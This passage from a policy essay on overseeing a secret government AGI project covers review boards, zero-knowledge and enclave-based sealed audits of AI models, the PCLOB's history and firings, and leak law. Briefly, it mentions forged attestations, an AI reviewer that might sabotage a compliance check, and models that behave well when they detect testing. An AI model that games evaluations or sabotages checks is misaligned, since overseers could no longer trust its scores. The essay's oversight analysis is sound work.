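| Question | Inspector general or GAO | JASON | One-off panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer see what matters? | Often, unless officials block the audit | What the sponsor shows it | What the project shows it |
| Understand it? | Only after hiring specialists | Probably | Yes, if well chosen |
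| Keep the post after criticizing? | The head of the GAO can, but inspectors general can't count on it | Depends on its next contract | The post ends anyway, but members can lose their clearances |
| Tell anyone outside? | Yes, after officials remove secrets | If the sponsor agrees | Yes, if agreed beforehand |
| Change a decision in time? | Only by persuading others | Only by persuading others | Only by persuading others |

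None of them can stop a decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a civilian board of technical experts that could. The board would have authority from Congress and the same access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors on site. The project would need a supermajority of the board to train a model, to refine the trained model or use it internally, and to give the model more access or computing power. Its technical staff would have to present a safety case each time.

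The proposal takes its appointment rules for the AGI board from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. The President nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must give the safety board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. An AGI board with a veto would be more like the British commissioner than any of the auditors in the table. Its members would still need clearances, and under current law the President could withdraw them in response to a vote he disliked.

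## Audits that do not reveal the secret

An auditor who has to see the secret needs a clearance, so the government can choose her and end her work by withdrawing it. Cryptographers have found ways for a reviewer to confirm some claims without seeing the material behind them. A reviewer who works this way has little to leak, so officials have fewer grounds to vet her or hold back her findings. But she learns less, and she has to trust the equipment that examines the secret for her.

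### Marbles and warheads

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets.

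If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held equal numbers of marbles. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, Bob would have left that pair unopened only one time in ten. Bob can't work out how many marbles came from the bags, because he never learned how many were already in the buckets. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

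*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser et al., 2014) describes how inspectors could confirm that an object a country is about to dismantle is a warhead without learning how to build one. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. These counts would normally form an image of the secret design, so the host, the country that owns the warheads, first loads each detector with the counts needed to cancel out that image. If the object matches a reference warhead, every detector ends up at the same agreed total and the image is blank. The inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object, so a host who brought a fake and detectors loaded to match it would escape detection only if the inspector happened to pair them.

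Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel, using one viewing angle, one beam energy and seven detectors. An arrangement identical to the reference produced an image that was blank except for statistical noise. Three of the four altered arrangements were easy to detect, and the fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminum, was borderline.

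They also calculated how often a host could cheat. Suppose the host presents ten objects, nine of them fake, and the measurement misses one mismatch in ten. The inspector has a 10 percent chance of pairing the objects as the host hoped, so the host escapes detection 19 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Three independent rounds would cut this to under 1 percent.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia pointed out two weaknesses of the method that also matter for AI. First, it proves only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. The inspector needs some other reason to believe that the reference warhead is real, such as having picked it from a deployed missile. Second, a failed test leaks information, because an image that isn't blank reveals part of what the host loaded into the detectors. Even an honest host could give away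 secrets by misaligning the equipment.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* later demonstrated a similar comparison using slower neutrons. But in 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best protocol as not fully worked out after decades of research.

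### A sealed test of an AI model

An AI project could use the same approach with different tools. A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash. A project that publishes the hash of its model weights has therefore committed itself to those weights without revealing them.

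The test would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave's hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. Each chip signs with a key it derives from secret numbers built in by the manufacturer, which publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

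The following protocol adapts two designs for private companies, from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

1. The project publishes hashes of its weights and training records. It adds a random number to each record first, so that nobody can guess what a short record contains and confirm the guess by hashing it.
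2. The reviewer writes a test and publishes its hash. Both sides approve the software that will run it.
3. The project starts the enclave. The hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list, along with a random number from the reviewer that stops the project from reusing an old statement.
4. The reviewer compares the list with hashes that she has calculated from the software's public source code. If they match, the project sends its weights and she sends her questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
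5. The enclave hashes the weights, runs the test and signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score.
6. The reviewer posts the signed statement in a public log, and the enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

Anyone can then check that the weights in the fifth step are the ones the project committed to in the first. A classical zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, convinces only the person taking part. As Marleau and colleagues explain, Bob can't use a record of his conversation with Alice to convince a third party, because he could have made it up. An audit for the public has to convince third parties, and a signature does that for everyone who trusts the signing key.

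The public log should also record each test when it starts, so that outsiders can tell if a project withholds results. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A project that hosts the enclave could also switch it off when a test is going badly.

In principle, a project could replace the enclave with a mathematical zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the score. Nobody would then have to trust a chip manufacturer, but Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower.

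### How many records must a reviewer check?

Tests examine only the finished model, so a reviewer needs the training records to find out whether the project broke its own rules during training. There may be millions of records, but she can check a random sample if she chooses it after the project has committed to the whole set. The project can commit by hashing every record, then hashing the hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it publishes. About 20 hashes link any record in a set of a million to the published one, so the project can't later replace a bad record with a clean one.

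Suppose 1 percent of the records breach the rules. The probability that 300 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach. The total number of records hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a million records as for 30,000.

Rare breaches are much harder to find. If one record in a thousand shows a breach, 300 checks find one only 26 percent of the time, and the reviewer needs about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. If a single file among a million describes a forbidden training run, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it. She could do better by sampling hours of chip use instead of files. A run that used 1 percent of the project's computing would then have a 95 percent chance of turning up in 300 draws, however few files described it. If she recognizes only half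 of the breaches she samples, her chance of finding that run falls to 78 percent.

Someone has to read the sampled records, which are classified. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to AI research, and suggests having an AI review an organization's code and report only possible violations. The AI could run in an enclave. But inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens every time, that nobody can trick the AI, and that the AI isn't sabotaging the check. They would have particular reason to worry if the AI came from the project under review.

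### What developers have tried

AI researchers have run parts of the sealed test at a small scale. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran in 2024. Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype in 2025. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of one of its own commercial models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

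| Experiment | Model | Test material | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | GPT-2, an old public model | Five rows of biology data | One type of AI chip (NVIDIA H100) in Microsoft's cloud |
| Cambridge prototype | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud |
| Gemini pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts from two organizations | One H100 in Google's cloud |

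The 2024 pilot mainly tested whether organizations could agree on what to run. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not show that either organization would trust the system with a real secret, because the model and the data were public stand-ins.

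The Cambridge prototype was slow because its enclaves could not use AI chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on an AI chip without an enclave. The compressed model scored 51 percent on a general knowledge test, against 59 percent for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on suitable AI chips could cost as little as five times the normal price.

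In the Gemini pilot, Google needed to protect its model weights, and AVERI, the nonprofit auditing institute where Brundage works, needed to protect dangerous-request prompts that no model had ever seen. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own test with private prompts, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge gaps in the pilot. Their design lets a developer hide parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

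AVERI's staff read the model's answers to score them. In a state AGI project, an answer that explained how to carry out an attack might itself be classified, so the scoring would also have to happen inside the enclave. The project's models would also need many chips working together, and the 2024 pilot's team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

On March 27, 2026, the US government's testing center, CAISI, announced a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes plans but no results. By early May the center had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments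 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The center has stopped publishing research, so outsiders may not learn whether the work with OpenMined succeeds.

### When the state owns the chips

Engineers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that rents out the computer. Trask and colleagues say the protection fails if that company colludes with the chip manufacturer or if the signing keys leak. A state AGI project would own the building and the computers, and the government might be able to design its own chips or compel the manufacturer to cooperate. If it obtained the signing keys, it could produce a validly signed statement that its model had passed a test that was never run.

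Custom chips would weaken the audit even if the government did not have the keys. The lowest layers of an enclave's software are secret, so reviewers have to trust the manufacturer about them. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable partly because every customer gets the same software, so nobody can alter it to deceive one particular reviewer. Chips made for only one government would lack that safeguard.

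Warhead researchers faced this problem first. According to Davinroy's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser said in 2015 that electronics are very hard to authenticate and that a warhead's owner would insist on using its own. The 2016 experiment avoided this problem by using detectors that contain no electronics and form bubbles when neutrons hit them. An AI audit can't avoid electronics this way, because the model needs them to run.

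The reviewer's last-minute choice would still help. The project could buy twenty ordinary commercial servers, and the reviewer could pick two for the test and take others away to examine. To cheat, a government would have to tamper with most of them and hope she didn't notice. The project would keep the two servers that had handled its weights, and a cleared inspector could watch them being installed.

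Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that an outsider who trusts any one of the enclaves can accept the result. But a single broken enclave could leak the weights. A project worried about espionage would probably prefer a single government-built system, which outsiders would have the least reason to trust.

Commitments are the most reliable method when outsiders can't trust the project's hardware, because checking a hash doesn't depend on it. If the project publishes a hash of its safety log every month, officials can't secretly rewrite the March log after an accident in June. A court or congressional committee that eventually obtains the log can check it against the published hash. The hash can't show that the entries were true when the staff wrote them, and it doesn't force the government to hand over the log.

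### What a valid result leaves open

Even if nobody has tampered with the hardware and the signature is genuine, the result doesn't prove that the tested model is the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues solve this for public services with a second enclave, which runs the model only if its hash matches the audited one and attaches a signed statement to every answer. On a classified military network, only people with access could check those statements. Any further training would change the hash and require a new audit. Changes to a model's instructions or tools are harder to spot, because they can alter its behavior without changing the hash of its weights.

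The result also does not prove that there is no second project, because a commitment covers only what the project has declared. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, partly because much of that research needs few chips. Scher cites one estimate that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Finding hidden sites would take other evidence, such as electricity use or chip purchases.

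The test may also measure the wrong thing. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the enclave will still sign a good score. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, and Scher notes that the field lacks evaluation methods that work reliably on models that can tell when they are being tested. A cleared auditor who saw a strange result could read the transcripts and ask the staff about it, but a reviewer outside the enclave might get only the score.

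The reviewer could ask for more detail, such as scores by topic or the full text of suspicious answers, but each addition reveals more. The software also runs only if both sides approve it, so the project could refuse any test it expected to fail. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has chosen. In a classified project, the reviewer could at least insist on the right to publish a general description of every test the project refused.

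## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Cryptography can confirm a model's score, but someone still has to judge whether a secret program is lawful and worth its risks, and then tell the public. The closest American example of a body that does this is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency whose members read classified files and publish their conclusions.

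### Powers and limits

The 9/11 Commission recommended such a board because it expected the government to gain new powers against terrorism. Congress agreed in the opening findings of the board's statute, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, that this shift of power called for stronger checks and balances.

The first Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, created in 2004, was part of the Executive Office of the President, and the President could remove its members at will. White House officials made more than 200 changes to its first report in 2007, and one member resigned in protest. Congress rebuilt the board that year as an independent agency with a full-time chairman and four part-time members, all nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, as beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* describes.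 Members serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The new board had no members until August 2012 and no chairman until May 2013.

By law, the board can see all relevant records that executive agencies hold, including classified ones, and can interview officials. Its members and staff need clearances. If an agency refuses a request, the board can complain to the head of that agency, who is supposed to provide access. A 2015 amendment excludes information about covert actions from the board's access.

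The board can't issue subpoenas itself and can only ask the Attorney General to subpoena a company or a private person. If the Attorney General refuses or narrows the request, the board must tell Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2000ee*. The same law requires the board to report to Congress and the President at least twice a year, to publish what it can, and to include the views of members who disagree.

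The Board reviews agencies' counterterrorism actions and advises them on new counterterrorism proposals, though they can ignore its advice. Before it supports a new power, it has to consider whether the agency has shown that the need for the power is balanced against privacy and civil liberties, and that there will be adequate supervision and guidelines to confine its use (PCLOB's *42 USC 2000ee* (2024)).

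### The telephone records report

The board's main test began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Thirteen senators asked the board to investigate and issue an unclassified report that the public could debate, according to Free Government Information.

The NSA ran its metadata program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at the time normally heard only the government's side, renewed the order about every ninety days. According to the board's overview, reprinted in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the program was meant to find communications between known and unknown terrorism suspects.

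Each day, telephone companies gave the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content. An analyst with reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism could look up every number it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those contacts. In the board's example, where every number has 75 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

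The board spent about seven months on the review. Its members read classified court opinions, questioned the intelligence agencies, and held public sessions with outside experts. The agencies had compiled a list of 54 terrorism cases in which their surveillance programs had supposedly helped, and twelve of those involved the telephone records.

PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (January 23, 2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, but he had not been planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. The program mostly gave investigators extra leads on people they already knew about, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. EPIC's *Oversight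 Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reported that the board's members unanimously agreed that the program had not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots. But the two dissenting members thought a program could be valuable as a precaution even if it had not yet stopped anything.

Three of the five members also concluded that the program was illegal. They gave four main reasons:

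1. When the NSA collected the records, they had no connection to any specific FBI investigation.
2. Nobody could call nearly every American's calls "relevant" to an investigation without emptying the word of meaning.
3. The orders made companies hand over new records every day as customers made calls, which the statute did not provide for.
4. The statute let the FBI obtain records, but these went to the NSA.

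The first recommendation was to end the program because it "lacks a viable legal foundation" (quoted in EFF, 2014). The Democratic majority voted for this, and the two Republicans, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, who had both worked at the Justice Department, dissented. Brand argued that the government's reading of the law was at least reasonable and that the courts should settle the question. All five members agreed on ten of the twelve recommendations, including keeping the records for three years instead of five.

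The board's members briefed President Obama on January 8, and he announced his own changes six days before the board published its report. Under these changes, analysts would trace calls no more than two steps from the first number and would need a judge's approval for each search. The White House rejected the board's finding that the program was illegal, and the surveillance court kept renewing its orders. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program, which Congress replaced in June. Bulk collection stopped at the end of November 2015, 22 months after the board had called it illegal.

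It is hard to say how much of this was the board's doing. Members of Congress (2025), in a brief supporting the board's independence, called the report instrumental to their work. But a panel of advisers appointed by Obama had already urged him to stop the government from storing the records, and the leaks, lawsuits and court ruling added to the pressure for change.

The recommendation that the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers may have had the most lasting effect. Congress adopted a version of it in 2015. Years later, one such lawyer warned the court that vetting travelers could expose Americans' identities, and the court limited what the NSA could pass on, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

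### Accepting Section 702

The board was much friendlier to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one, with the help of American companies. This collection includes messages between those foreigners and Americans, and agencies can later search for the Americans' messages.

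In July 2014 the board concluded that the core of the program was lawful and valuable, but that parts of it came close to being unconstitutional. It made ten recommendations, mostly for tighter rules on searches about Americans. By 2016, according to the board's own count, agencies had adopted all 22 recommendations from its two reports at least in part or had taken significant steps toward them. The board therefore had more influence when it asked for adjustments than when it asked the government to stop, though adjustments were also easier to accept.

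The 2023 report again supported keeping Section 702, this time with 19 recommendations. The members split three to two over the main recommendation, which would have required a court's approval before agencies could read the results of searches about Americans. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, wrote a long separate statement with their own recommendations. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the board's chair, told The Record that separate statements by members were the norm. In April 2024 a similar warrant requirement failed on a tie vote in the House of Representatives.

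These disagreements made the reports more useful to outsiders. Readers without access to the classified evidence could see where five people who had read it agreed. Everyone on the 2023 board, including members who wanted a court to approve searches, thought the program produced valuable intelligence. Their agreement is much better evidence of the program's value than an agency's own claim.

### Reviewing what had already leaked

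The board fully investigated the NSA's telephone records program only after newspapers had described it. The agency had been collecting the records since 2001, with the surveillance court's approval since 2006.

One explanation is that the board had barely started work. It had no members for most of that time, and its chairman took office only days before the first story appeared. A fully staffed board might have found the program and objected in private, or pressed officials to declassify it. When the board reviewed Section 702, it persuaded the intelligence agencies to declassify roughly a hundred facts.

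The other explanation is that a board like this needs a leak before it can do its most useful work. The senators could publicly ask for an unclassified report only because the public already knew about the program. If the program had still been secret, the board could have written the same analysis, but officials would have decided whether anyone outside the government and a few congressional committees could read it.

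A later case points toward the second explanation. The board spent years examining XKEYSCORE, an NSA search system that Snowden had also exposed, and finished a report in 2020 that remained classified. In 2021, board member Travis LeBlanc publicly called the review superficial and compared the report to a book report, but he could do so only after officials had cleared his statement.

Neither case is conclusive, since a successful private objection to a secret program would leave no public trace. The board would find it easier to discuss an AGI project that the government had announced than one whose existence was secret.

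### The firings

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, LeBlanc and fellow Democrat Edward Felten, a computer scientist, received emails asking them to resign within two days. They refused and Trump fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also fired Franklin. One of the board's five seats was already vacant, so the firings left only Williams. Without the three members needed for a quorum, the board could no longer act as a board (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

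The emails went out so early in Trump's term that they are weak evidence he was punishing a particular finding, but future members would know that the job offers little security. Failing to fill vacancies can have the same effect as dismissing members, and it also left the board without a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the firings were unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. On July 1 the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law, the court reasoned that Congress can limit the President's removal power only by saying so explicitly, which this statute doesn't do. The court then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which is about the firing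 of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions from dismissal without cause. In October it declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board, according to the law firm Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026).

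The privacy board's case is still pending. The appeals court heard it on November 17, 2026, together with a dispute over another small agency (Birle (2026), *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The members' lawyer pointed out that Congress had taken the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). In an earlier brief, the members said that under this clause they had served at the President's pleasure, and that Congress had also given them fixed terms (MLex (2025), *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*). The Justice Department answered that if Congress had wanted to limit removal when it rewrote the statute in 2007, it would have said so clearly.

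Even if the judges accept the members' reading of the statute, they must still decide whether *Slaughter* makes the removal protection unconstitutional. The members' best argument is probably that their board only investigates and advises, whereas the Federal Trade Commission enforces laws and the appeals court had found that labor board members wield substantial executive power. A ruling on that argument would determine whether Congress can protect members of an advisory AGI watchdog from removal. If the judges rule only that the statute lacks an explicit protection, Congress could write one and test it in court.

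### One member left

The board kept publishing after it lost its quorum. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, it adopted a policy that lets its professional staff finish and release reports as long as one member remains, as Williams explained in a speech. Under this policy, the staff published a new review of Section 702 on April 2, 2026, with Williams as the only member listed (PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026)).

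The review was favorable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, it found that the FBI had followed the latest rules for searches about Americans 98.5 percent of the time, and that these searches had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. It also raised concern that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told Nextgov (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026) that a former Trump appointee had written a report in favor of more warrantless spying and that "no one should fall for it".

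The staff may well be right about the figures, and earlier boards also found Section 702 valuable. But outsiders had less reason to trust the conclusion, because there was no one on the other side who had read the same evidence and could publish a dissent. Even the Volokh Conspiracy post, which praised the review, said that classification made the review's section on vetting travelers hard to follow, and that it was unclear whether the public had enough facts to debate the subject.

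Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* attributes the stalled negotiations that summer to Democrats' objections to the acting head of intelligence.

The board's record on the five questions depends heavily on whether it has enough members.

| Question | 2014, with five members | Since January 2025, with one |
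|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer see what matters? | Yes, within counterterrorism | The same legal access, but fewer people to use it |
| Understand it? | The law, yes; the members were all lawyers and relied on others for the technology | Staff include technologists, but the computer scientist on the board is gone |
| Keep the post after criticizing? | Yes, in practice | No legal protection that courts have upheld |
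| Tell anyone outside? | Yes, at length, once officials had cleared the text | Yes, but only through staff reports without dissents |
| Change a decision in time? | Partly, and 22 months late | No sign of it |

### What an AGI board would need

Congress would first have to widen the board's scope. The board's law is about terrorism, so it wouldn't cover an AGI project that the government justified by competition with China, unless an agency used the AI against terrorists. The board's concern with civil liberties would still be useful, because a project's leaders might use the AI to monitor critics or their own staff. But the law would also have to cover the danger of losing control of the AI, which has little to do with privacy. Congress would also need to remove the law's exception for covert action, or the government could put the most sensitive uses of the AI under that exception.

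The board would also need many more technical people. It can already hire technologists, but judging whether government agents followed search rules is much easier than judging whether a model has hidden goals. The $10 million that Congress authorized for the whole agency in 2011 would pay for only a few of the higher-level audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Building a team that could run its own tests would take more than a year, so Congress would have to start before the project did.

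Protecting the Oversight Board's members from removal has been harder since *Slaughter*, but a case about Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, suggests a way to do it. By law, the broadcaster's director can be removed only with the approval of an advisory board. Trump had dismissed six of that board's seven members, so when officials tried to fire the director in 2025, the board could not approve it. On November 10, 2026, a unanimous appeals court blocked the removal (RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026)). The judges reasoned that the President still had control because he could replace the board members, and the new members could then remove the director.

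Congress could protect the chief inspector of an AGI project in the same way. A President who wanted to fire her would first need the Senate to confirm board members willing to do it. This protection might not survive in court. The government may appeal, and in another case it argues that the Constitution lets the President dismiss lower-ranking officials despite laws that protect them, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. Her security clearance would need separate protection.

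A board with authority to halt work is harder to protect from presidential removal. Stopping a training run is an exercise of executive power, and the more of that power board members have, the harder it is to distinguish them from Federal Trade Commission members. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a civilian board with a veto, which would face this difficulty. Congress could put the watchdog in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO, where the President could not fire its members. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so that watchdog could examine the project but not stop it.

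Congress could get part of the effect of a veto through the budget. It sometimes withholds money from an agency until a required report arrives, and it could withhold the money for each major training run until the board published its findings. Firing the board's members would then delay the project. An administration might challenge this as a disguised veto, or appoint members who would approve anything. Congress also tends to let the President waive such conditions for national security, but it could require each waiver to be public, so that voters would at least know the project had gone ahead without a review.

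## Leaks, the press and the Espionage Act

The privacy board investigated the NSA's telephone records program only after Edward Snowden, who worked for one of the agency's contractors, gave documents about it to reporters. Some scholars think this is the normal pattern, in which courts, Congress and inspectors either miss a serious abuse or can't talk about it, and the public finds out because an insider breaks the law.

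The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in a 2013 book on state secrecy that judges tend to believe agencies. In 1980 the CIA refused to tell the activist Morton Halperin what it had paid some private lawyers, because a foreign analyst might infer the size of a covert operation from a large legal bill. According to a review of Sagar's book in the Claremont Review of Books, the judge accepted this and said that courts lacked the expertise to second-guess the agency. Sagar also argued that Congress depends on the executive branch for its facts. Giving a few lawmakers access to everything wouldn't help much, since they would also be working in secret and the public would have to trust them.

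In *Secrets and Leaks*, another review of the book, Aftergood (2014) thinks Sagar gives up on official channels too soon. The classification appeals panel completely overturned agencies' decisions in 27 percent of its cases between 1996 and 2012, and partly overturned them in another 41 percent. In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary chose to declassify decades of nuclear secrets. These are real exceptions, but they mostly concerned the past, and neither involved officials exposing an abuse while it was still going on.

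### Why governments put up with leaks

American presidents regularly denounce leaks but rarely prosecute them. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counted roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under Obama. He found the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to catch and trials expose more secrets, inadequate because agencies reported only a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department, and the department seldom used its strongest tool, subpoenas to reporters.

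Pozen concluded that leaks are useful to the people in charge. Senior officials often give reporters secrets on purpose, which he calls "plants", or pass them on with unclear authority, which he calls "pleaks". Unnamed officials described the American drone program to the press, for example, so the government could influence opinion about it without formally admitting that it existed. If prosecutors went after every unauthorized leak, readers would know that any unpunished leak was a plant. The government therefore does not punish most unauthorized leaks. Its tolerance also reassures Congress and the press that they can learn about secret programs without watching them constantly.

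Sagar (2013) replied in *Creaky Leviathan* that officials gain nothing from leaks that harm or embarrass them. He argued that experienced readers can usually spot a leak that officials planted by asking whom it benefits, so punishing the other leaks would reveal little about which ones were planted. He thought the government held back from punishing leaks because prosecuting reporters brought terrible publicity and aggressive subpoenas would drive leakers to foreign publishers.

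If Pozen is right, officials will tolerate leaks about an AGI project as long as they want to plant stories about it themselves. If Sagar is right, they will tolerate leaks only while stopping them would do serious political damage, and an administration that doesn't mind bad publicity could crack down at any time.

### A remedy nobody voted for

Sagar objected to leaks partly because citizens choose the officials who decide what to keep secret, or choose the people who appoint them, but don't choose the leaker, the reporter or the publisher. The Claremont review quotes his conclusion that their decisions "constitute a form of usurpation". Leaks also damage public debate, because officials answer them with leaks of their own and readers can't tell which to believe. He nonetheless thought suppressing them would be worse, and called this "bitter medicine".

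He proposed five conditions for a justified leak, which Aftergood lists. The leak must:

1. reveal an abuse of public authority
2. rest on clear and convincing evidence
3. pose no disproportionate threat to public safety
4. be as limited in scope and scale as possible
5. come from someone who makes their identity public, unless the wrongdoing is gross

Snowden's case shows how hard these conditions are to apply. Aftergood thought he had met most of them, with the third and fourth in dispute. The Claremont reviewer thought he had met only the last. Sagar feels some sympathy for Snowden but believes he did the country great harm, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*. Part of the disagreement is political, but the third condition depends on how much damage the leak did. Intelligence agencies keep most of that evidence secret, so outsiders have trouble judging a leak for the same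 reason they have trouble judging the program.

Both reviewers objected that Snowden fled instead of standing trial, a point Sagar's conditions don't address. Judge T.S. Ellis, hearing a leak case in 2009, said he had no problem with people disclosing secrets if they accepted the consequences. This demand would be fairer if American law let leakers explain to a jury why they leaked.

### Section 793

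The government prosecutes leakers largely under the Espionage Act (American Constitution Society, 2017), most often under the part that is now Section 793 of the federal criminal code. That section makes it a crime to willfully give information "relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it, or to willfully keep such documents without authority. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

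Congress wrote the Act to catch spies, decades before the modern classification system, and Section 793 doesn't distinguish between selling a document to an enemy and giving it to a newspaper. Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who sent satellite photographs to a British military magazine, argued that the Act covered only spying. A federal appeals court rejected his argument in 1988. Prosecutors must prove that leakers knew they were breaking the law, but not that they wanted to hurt the country.

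The Espionage Act contains no exception for information that the public ought to have, so judges generally treat a leaker's reasons as irrelevant to guilt, though leakers can explain them at sentencing. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, was tried for leaking the Pentagon Papers, the classified history of the Vietnam War. When his lawyer asked why he had copied them, the prosecutor objected and the judge wouldn't let Ellsberg answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct.

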